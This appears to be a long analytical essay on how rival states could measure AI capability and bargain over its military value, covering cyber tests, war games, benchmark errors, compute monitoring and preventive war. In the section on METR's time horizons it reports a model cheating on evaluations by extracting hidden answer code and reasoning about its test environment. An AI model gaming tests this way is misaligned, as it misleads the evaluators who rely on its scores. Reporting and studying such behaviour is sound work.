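Even if the United States and China exchanged test scores, each government would still have to work out what the scores meant for a war. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of victory. An analyst has to estimate how the model would perform in real operations, how many copies could run at once, how far the armed forces and industry had adopted it, and how well the opponent could defend itself. Then the analyst has to judge how much these factors would change the outcome of the fighting. Analysts have some good evidence for the early steps but almost none for this last one.

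### From the test to the war

Much of the public evidence about cyber operations comes from simulated company networks. When Mythos Preview first took one over, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Newer models have taken over a harder simulated network, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can get into a real organisation. But a military command network may have staff watching for intruders and no connection to the internet. Anyone who can't see secret tests can only guess how well a model would do against one.

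How much extra copies help depends on why attempts fail. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 30 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But the copies are all the same model, so they may all fail for the same reason. If the model can always break into 30 per cent of these networks and never into the rest, a thousand copies will do no better than one. In a real war, early failures might also alert the defenders.

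Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking two quantities for each country. "National Inference Compute" would be the rate at which the country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be how long the country's computers take to be ready after its government decides to use them for a national purpose. Chip counts give a rough idea of the rate, but a government may not know how quickly it could mobilise its computers until it tries.

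Numbers matter for physical weapons too. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), writing for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examine how AI could affect four contests, including quantity against quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from their report, based on a mathematical model that dates back to the First World War, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a more advanced force. The best-known model of that period is Lanchester's square law, which calculates a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. To beat a side with twice as many drones, the smaller side would need drones more than four times as good. The law assumes that every drone can fire at every enemy drone, which may not be true in a real battle.

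A better model is worth little until somebody uses it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to field new technology. This is more plausible for ships and aircraft than for hacking, since an intelligence agency might start using a better model within days. But adoption takes effort even in cyber defence. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that the Army invited 14 senior executives from technology companies to a half-day exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026 to speed up its adoption of AI agents. The AI might also refuse to help. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that a superintelligent system unwilling to help its own country disempower others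 would be a strong safeguard.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. In a two-week project, AISI staff used a range of frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. If a rival did this across its military networks, earlier test scores would overstate what an attacker could achieve. Outsiders can't easily check whether a rival has done this. The rival may also be wrong about its own security. Rendall and colleagues note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised it.

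There are no data on the last step, from these advantages to the outcome of a war, because no two great powers have fought with AI of this kind. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon writes that analysts have to rely on models and simulations with many assumptions. He says AI might improve their forecasts, but it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or highly misleading.

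### Agreeing on the lead but not on its value

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose A and B agree that A's AI is six months ahead, and that without this lead each side would have an even chance of winning. A thinks each month of lead adds 6 percentage points to A's chance, while B thinks it adds only 1. So A puts its chance at 0.50 + 6 × 0.06 = 0.86, and B puts A's chance at 0.56.

The gap is 0.30, but the two sides can tolerate only 0.25 when war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A demands at least 0.86 × 0.8, or about 0.69, of the prize. B will concede at most 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.2, or about 0.65, so they can't make a deal even though they agree on the measurement.

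A and B need to agree more closely, though not exactly, on what a month's lead is worth. Measuring the lead more precisely wouldn't help. If B raised its figure from 1 point to 2, it would put A's chance at 0.62, the gap between their estimates would shrink to 0.24, and a deal would be possible. A shorter lead would also help. If B kept its figure at 1 point, the gap would grow by 5 points with each month of lead, so a deal would be possible at five months or less.

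To get from a test score to an estimate of power, an analyst has to make five further judgements, about real operations, copies, adoption, defences and the effect on the fighting. Suppose sides A and B start from the same test score and these judgements multiply together. If A is 43 per cent more optimistic than B about each of them, A's estimate will be about six times B's (1.43⁵ ≈ 6), and the two can differ this much without either being foolish.

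Which side thinks the lead is worth more also matters. If A thought each month was worth 1 point and B thought it was worth 6, A would accept as little as 0.45 and B would concede as much as 0.89. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. A Chinese government that believed this might fight because it feared the future, but not because it underestimated the American lead.

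### Could a small lead be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of A's view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness. He predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". According to Lawfare's summary, he thinks this could happen if AI used sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons, then disabled them with billions of tiny drones.

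Miles Brundage, who also used to work at OpenAI, makes a more recent case in the Perry World House collection. He argues that the Cold War rivals had a long time to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. But he doubts that a country could easily keep a large lead, because AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models.

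The results from AISI's hardest network support the idea that a few months can matter. A state with GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed to break in, while one with GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, would probably have succeeded.

Pruet and colleagues describe how a similar jump could occur in military planning. Suppose moving supplies to a certain port looks sensible for the next five decisions but leads to disaster at the sixth. A planning system that can reliably look only five decisions ahead will fall into this trap, and an opponent that can look six ahead can set it. A small improvement in planning could therefore have a large effect. They also imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the sensors would have gained a century's worth of progress at the old speed, and navies might be able to find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The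 tenfold speedup is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a decisive advantage. AI would have to cause a sudden leap in military strength, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment discuss three ways AI might do this: by finding and destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, by disabling the networks that control them, or by improving missile defences.

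Fearon thinks none of these is likely to work reliably. A strike meant to disarm a nuclear power has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to destroy 200 weapons and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. It would destroy them all only about 13 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent for each weapon, it would miss at least one in about 18 per cent of attempts.

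The target could also make the attack harder. Fearon mentions decoys, stricter separation of nuclear systems from outside networks, and bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. If AI made it possible to track submarines in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He also expects slow implementation to reduce the advantage of a lead. Factories still have to build a well-designed drone swarm, and an armed force that adopts it has to make thousands of small decisions about how to use it.

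He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In such a crisis, a side that cares more about the dispute may win despite having worse AI, and capability tests can't measure how much it cares.

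Fearon's argument is strongest for wars in which a nuclear power's survival is at stake. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a country's conventional operations could be much stronger for a while if it alone could disrupt its enemy's communications. A six-month lead therefore seems unlikely to let either country conquer the other, but it might matter in a short, limited war. The value of a lead is probably most disputed for limited wars, where agreement about p matters most.

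### War games with AI players

War games could help governments find out why their estimates differ. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a game with members of both parties from two House of Representatives committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the politicians played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played the Chinese government and tried to delay American forces by attacking the US transport system. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

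Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional ones, such as ports and freight railways, and five concerned AI and data, such as the software that plans logistics. A side won at a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The game had three moves:

- The Americans spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while rail and air transport kept running.
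- The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers, terminals and the government.
- The Americans went on defending a broad range of targets. Red Kraken attacked undefended AI logistics software, aiming to corrupt the data that officials would use to schedule cargo.

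CSIS concluded that Beijing could slow an American mobilisation by combining selective disruption with false data, and that each defensive choice showed the attacker where to go next. These findings are useful to people who protect ports, but the game's scoring rule favoured concentrated attacks. For example, if each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, an attacker could put six on each of five targets and win all five. The game also didn't measure how much a port delay of three to five days would change the chance of winning a war over Taiwan, or how the result would change if the attacker's AI were six months better.

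Results also depend on who plays. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game about a Taiwan Strait crisis in December 2024. Human players acting as the US National Security Council repeatedly raised the stakes and showed that they were willing to confront China, while an AI in the same role played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. In the institute's later game about an Arctic crisis, described in *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia over five turns covering about 24 hours. The organisers assessed whether its behaviour fitted known Russian practice. That is a sensible check, but an AI can imitate Russian habits well and still be wrong about who would win.

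Larger games can include more detail. The US Air Force's GE 26 wargame in March 2026 had more than 150 participants and lasted two weeks, and ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* reports that physics-based models helped decide the results. Players can use physics to work out whether a missile would reach a ship, but not how quickly a headquarters would learn to trust a new AI system.

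With AI on both sides, researchers could repeat a game many times. Fifty runs would usually be enough to tell whether A's chance of winning was nearer 0.86 or 0.56 under the rules of the game. But if the designers had assumed that each month's lead was worth 6 points, the result would be close to 0.86 even if that assumption were wrong. It might be most useful for two governments to each run the same game with the other's assumptions. They could then see which assumption accounted for most of the gap between their estimates, and look for evidence about it.

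### Live defenders, forecasts and joint assessments

Cyber exercises with live defenders could provide some of that evidence. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia already runs a yearly exercise, Locked Shields, in which national teams defend networks against human attackers. Organisers could run a similar exercise with an AI attacker, first against no defenders, then against a human team, and then against a human team with its own AI. If the attacker's success rate fell from 100 to 20 per cent when defenders were present, both governments would have a better idea of how far to discount the usual scores. They would still have to guess how closely the defenders resembled the other side's.

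Forecasting panels have predicted test scores well. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent in a year, and they were roughly right. A panel can't build a track record on wars between great powers, but it could forecast events that affect p and happen sooner, such as when a navy will start using a new model.

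Suppose A's assumptions imply an 80 per cent chance of such an event within six months, and B's imply 40 per cent. An observer who first gave both sets of assumptions equal weight should give A's a 67 per cent probability after one such event and, if the events were independent, 89 per cent after three. This would work best for events that both governments could see, but armed forces often keep new equipment secret.

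Joint technical assessments would let Chinese and American experts examine the same evidence. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has more than 100 authors, which shows that a large group can write a shared assessment of AI risks. A contributor to a publication by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that many experts in both countries have similar concerns about where AI is heading.

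Experts can agree more easily on a danger they share than on which of their countries would win a war. A joint panel of American and Chinese experts could test a model against a defended network and publish the result. The panel would find it much harder to estimate how soon the Chinese navy could use that model, because the Chinese members might not know, and if they did, they probably wouldn't be allowed to tell the Americans.

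## How far can the measurements be trusted?

An analyst who turns a test score into an estimate of p also has to allow for errors in the score itself, which can be large. In 2026, METR published three estimates for one model that differed by a factor of more than 20, and another model got two very different scores on the same benchmark on the same day.

### When models outgrow the tests

METR sums up a model's ability as its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and the model is typically several times faster. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve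 crosses 50 per cent.

METR can't estimate a model's time horizon well if the model hardly ever fails. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, according to the update list in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

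The choice of tasks also affects estimates below that ceiling. When METR switched to the larger collection, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. A test with few tasks is also easier to game. In 2025, when the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have trained its models for them, perhaps without meaning to.

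Adding longer tasks helps, but someone has to work out how long they take people. Three people attempting a 200-hour task would need 15 working weeks between them, and some might fail. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the human times could cut the best models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, though the cut could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times are systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

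ErnestScribbler also finds that the doubling time of the time horizon changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Evaluators therefore know much more about how fast models are improving than about how good they are. Even the trend needs careful reading, because equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

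METR published a new round of tests on 20 November, with far longer tasks than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

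METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the figure was over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

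The scoring rule also affects which model appears to be ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol, at 11.3 hours, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

Neither rule is obviously right for estimating p. A hacker who gets into a network by a route its designers never considered has still got in, so some of what METR calls cheating might be useful in a war. But a model that passes a test by finding the answers has shown only a skill that wouldn't help it against an enemy's network, where there are no answers to find. An analyst would have to read the records of individual attempts to tell the two apart. Two governments that chose different rules could reach very different estimates from the same runs.

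### The software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the material it can take into account at one time).

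The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, but the higher one is a better guide to what a state could do in a war. A government that tested a rival's model with generic tools could score it 37 points too low and have no way of knowing.

### Faulty questions

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong, including SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a perfect programmer might have scored only 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which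 would push their scores up, though not necessarily by the same amount as the faulty tests pushed them down.

Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, and cut the hardest section from 50 problems to 43, as its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets out. The best score on that section had been about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

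The corrections can explain only part of that rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58 per cent. Faulty questions matter more when an official compares two models whose scores are a few points apart than when models are improving this quickly. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so the section can't show whether a later model is better.

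### What a failed test proves

A model's score is best treated as a lower bound on what it can do in the test, unless it cheated or had seen the answers before. A model that fails to break into a network, for example, might have succeeded if the testers had used different tools or prompts, or had a larger budget.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a member of METR's staff, gives examples of scores that seem to have been too low. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

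A monitoring office could estimate how far its tests had understated models' capabilities by retesting last year's models with this year's tools. If an old model's score rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the office would know that its original figure was at least 20 points too low, and would have reason to doubt its figures for newer models. It still couldn't be sure that 60 per cent was the most the old model could score. A government can therefore prove that its AI is strong more easily than it can prove that it is weak, because a rival can always attribute a poor result to a lack of effort.

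Models can also recognise that they are in a test, and may perform differently when they do. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. Testers can't assume that a model will perform the same in real use.

### Neat tests and messy work

A model may also do much worse at real work than in tests. METR's main collection consists of self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers have used automatic marking to train models in coding and mathematics, but find this harder for work where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's November tests included some work of this harder kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

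In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmarks with what AI companies report about their own research. In the companies' reports, models complete tasks 80 per cent of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusts for things like ambiguous instructions, and about nine minutes long at Google. His estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

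Some of this difference arises because METR times paid professionals who are new to each task. An expert who already knew the code might finish up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would still leave a three- or fourfold difference.

Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. In a separate breakdown, the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The differences are even larger outside software. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen than for software tasks.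 A model with a time horizon of two hours for software might manage only one to three minutes on such tasks.

The size of this error in an estimate of p probably depends on the military task. A hacker usually knows whether an attack has worked, so success in cyber tests may carry over fairly well to real operations, leaving aside the effect of live defenders. There is more reason to doubt planning scores, because a general may not know for weeks whether a plan was good.

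### Counting compute instead

Inspectors can count chips and training runs without these problems, but they then have to infer ability from compute, and the relationship between the two keeps changing as training methods improve. The rate of change is poorly known. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, which compounds to between 9 and 3,600 over two years. An inspector who knew exactly how much compute a rival had used to train a model would therefore still know very little about how it compared with one trained with the same amount two years earlier.

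The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because DeepSeek had built it with far less infrastructure than American companies used for their best models. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses this example to warn that chips and data centres can be misleading signs of a rival's AI capabilities. A government could miss a rival's new algorithm, or see the rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was advancing quickly in AI.

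Daley notes that letting a finished model reason for longer can add capabilities without a new training run for inspectors to detect. He still thinks training compute is worth monitoring for now, because a large run needs a lot of chips and power and leaves evidence before the model is ready.

Tracking training compute alone can miss much of the progress in AI capabilities, as recent work at Anthropic shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks that four METR researchers spent at the company, found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its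 own development?* METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

Naam reports a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, inspectors who tracked a company's whole research effort might have noticed the change, but those who only checked whether its training runs were growing faster would not have.

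### Unreleased models and redacted evidence

METR could measure this acceleration partly because Anthropic gave it access to three unreleased models that the company had finished training between July and October. A document that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimate rose to 1.9 once METR included data from the newer models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. A foreign government without access to the internal models could have drawn that conclusion in good faith.

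Readers can't check METR's assessment for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, and METR was able to disclose the redactions. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR estimated the overall acceleration in October at about 2, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

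Secrecy of this kind can make it hard to correct for a developer's interests, even when the developer's reasons for it are sincere. Anthropic invited METR in while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up, but fear of regulation could have given Anthropic a reason to understate the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight, because employees had answered them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

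OpenAI had similar powers over METR's post about Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

Governments have their own reasons to mislead. AI Frontiers suggests that China might spread false information to appear less advanced than it is, so that the United States wouldn't sabotage its projects. A government that wanted concessions might instead exaggerate its capabilities, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles.

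### What officials can learn from uncertain scores

Some errors affect all models in the same way. If METR overstates how long its tasks take people, American and Chinese models will both appear to have longer time horizons than they really do, but the comparison between them may still be sound. METR says the error bars are a bit smaller for comparisons than for absolute values, although it doesn't think it matters much whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent better than the previous best.

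Officials can therefore learn which of two models is better at a particular task if the same team tests both with equal care and the difference is large. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differed so much in how well they attacked AISI's Zero Energy network that a modest scoring error wouldn't change which one scored higher.

The measurements can't show how far ahead a country is overall. Its models may be better than a rival's at hacking but worse at planning, and there is no agreed way to combine the two. Even on a single scale, a lead in months is hard to measure precisely. If time horizons double every four months, an estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 is off by nearly five months of progress.

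Suppose A and B each test only their own models, on their own tasks, and tell each other the results. The results suggest that A is six months ahead, but A's tasks could overstate or understate its models' abilities by a factor of 2.3, so its real lead could be from about 1 to 11 months. Suppose also that the two governments agree that they would be evenly matched without the lead, and that each month of it adds 3 percentage points to A's chance of winning. If A believes its lead is 11 months and B believes it is 1 month, A will put its own chance of winning at 83 per cent and B will put it at 53 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, this 30-point gap is too wide for a deal.

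If both governments used the same tasks, this error would affect their scores in much the same way, and their estimates of the lead would differ less. The estimates would still be wrong if one government had kept its best model out of the tests.

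## Can monitoring help when the balance of power is shifting quickly?

Two governments could have perfect measurements, agree exactly on p, and still go to war because one of them expected to be much weaker in a few years. That government might accept a fair division of whatever is in dispute if it could count on keeping its share. But whatever its rival promises today, the rival will be able to demand more once it is stronger. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides now but one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. A side that attacks now because it expects to be weaker later is making a *preventive attack*.

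### A war without a mistake

The one-period bargaining model can be extended to two periods, each with a prize worth 1. A rising side, R, makes offers to a declining side, D. If they fight in the first period, D wins with probability 0.8. The winner keeps both prizes, but the war destroys a fifth of each.

Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.28 to D. The value of peace depends on how far D's chance of winning will fall.

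- If it will fall to 0.1, a war in the second period would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to D, so R will offer 0.08. In the first period, R can't give D more than the whole prize. The best peace is therefore worth 1.08, and D fights.
- If it will fall only to 0.5, R will have to offer 0.40 in the second period. The best peace is worth 1.40, so D prefers it to war.

The dividing line is 0.35, where peace and war are both worth 1.28 to D.

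When D's chance falls to 0.1, both sides would do better with a deal that gave D 1.4 and R 0.6 than with the war. R can expect only 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 from fighting. But D can't receive more than 1 in the first period, so R would have to hand over 0.4 in the second, when 0.08 would be enough to keep D from fighting. D has no reason to believe that R would give up more than that. Both sides know every number in the example, so better measurement can't prevent this war.

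Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race for it assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If Chinese and Russian leaders assume the same, they have a reason to attack before the American project is finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if it kept the project secret, if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, or if they thought they might win the race themselves. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

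The more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a preventive attack is. When D's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.1, D attacks only if war would destroy less than a third of each prize. A nuclear war would probably destroy much more than that. Katzke and Futerman worry that a government might therefore choose a limited attack, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, and hope that the other side would not escalate.

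### When the rising side chooses to arm

In the example, D's decline simply happens, as it might if R's economy were growing faster. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. They show that if a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to shift the balance of power before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

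With the same numbers, if R doesn't arm, D's chance stays at 0.8, and R offers 0.64 in each period and keeps 0.72 in total. If R arms and D sees it in time, D attacks and R can expect only 0.32. If R arms without D noticing, R gives D 0.64 in the first period and 0.08 in the second, and keeps 1.28. Leaving aside the cost of the weapons, secret arming is worth trying unless D has at least a 58 per cent chance of catching it in time. D could therefore miss quite a lot and still deter R, as long as R believed that D would act on what it found.

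Governments don't usually attack as soon as they see a rival arming. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent. The rival may finish the bomb unnoticed while the state waits, or the state may attack a programme that is much less advanced than it thought.

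A lack of news makes such a mistaken attack more likely. In the model, a programme has two stages, and the observer sometimes receives a report of which stage the programme is in. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of completing its current stage in any period, the observer should put the chance that it is in the final stage at 33 per cent after five periods without a report, and at 50 per cent after ten. A report that the programme is still in its first stage brings the estimate back to zero. Regular, believable evidence that a rival has not advanced could therefore prevent an attack.

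Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes evidence from 219 cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases where analysts thought a nuclear weapon was less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent where they thought it was further off. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought a weapon was near. Even 6 per cent of all 219 cases would be only 13 attacks, so the difference between the two rates depends on very few events.

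Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage nuclear programmes. A government that learns that a rival's programme has made little progress may relax, which gives the rival time to succeed. Better intelligence could therefore lead to fewer preventive wars and more nuclear states.

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor on 7 June 1981 fits the idea that attackers wait until a threat seems close, because Israel struck shortly before the reactor was due to start operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the attack had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Others think it sped the programme up. Outsiders had been able to watch the reactor, but Iraq went on to build a much larger programme to enrich uranium in secret, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

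### How AI differs from a reactor

Debs and Monteiro's argument applies to AI only if a rival can recognise an investment as arming. Governments deliberately choose to build reactors and missile factories, but companies build most AI data centres to serve customers, and they will keep building them whether or not a rival government feels threatened. These data centres may still produce a model that shifts the balance of power, but a threat to attack a country for letting its companies build them would be hard to believe and, if carried out, hard to justify.

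AI also lacks the clear endpoint that Bas and Coe's model relies on. They assume the observer finds out at once when its rival gets the bomb. A developer can improve an AI model a little every week, with no single moment at which it becomes decisive, so a government that plans to wait until the last minute can't be sure when that is.

A preventive attack is only useful before the power shift. Bombing a reactor before it has made any plutonium delays a nuclear weapon, but destroying a data centre after a model has finished training may achieve much less, because the developer could have copied the model to other sites. The nuclear cases also gave governments years to decide. Bas and Coe count a nuclear weapon as near when it is less than four years away, whereas the best AI models went from failing on AISI's hardest practice network to succeeding every time within a few months.

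These differences make it harder to deter AI development by threatening war. A smaller threat might be more believable.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to dominate its rivals by building superintelligence, the rivals would sabotage the project. Because states would expect this, they would have less reason to try. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

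*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It says stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

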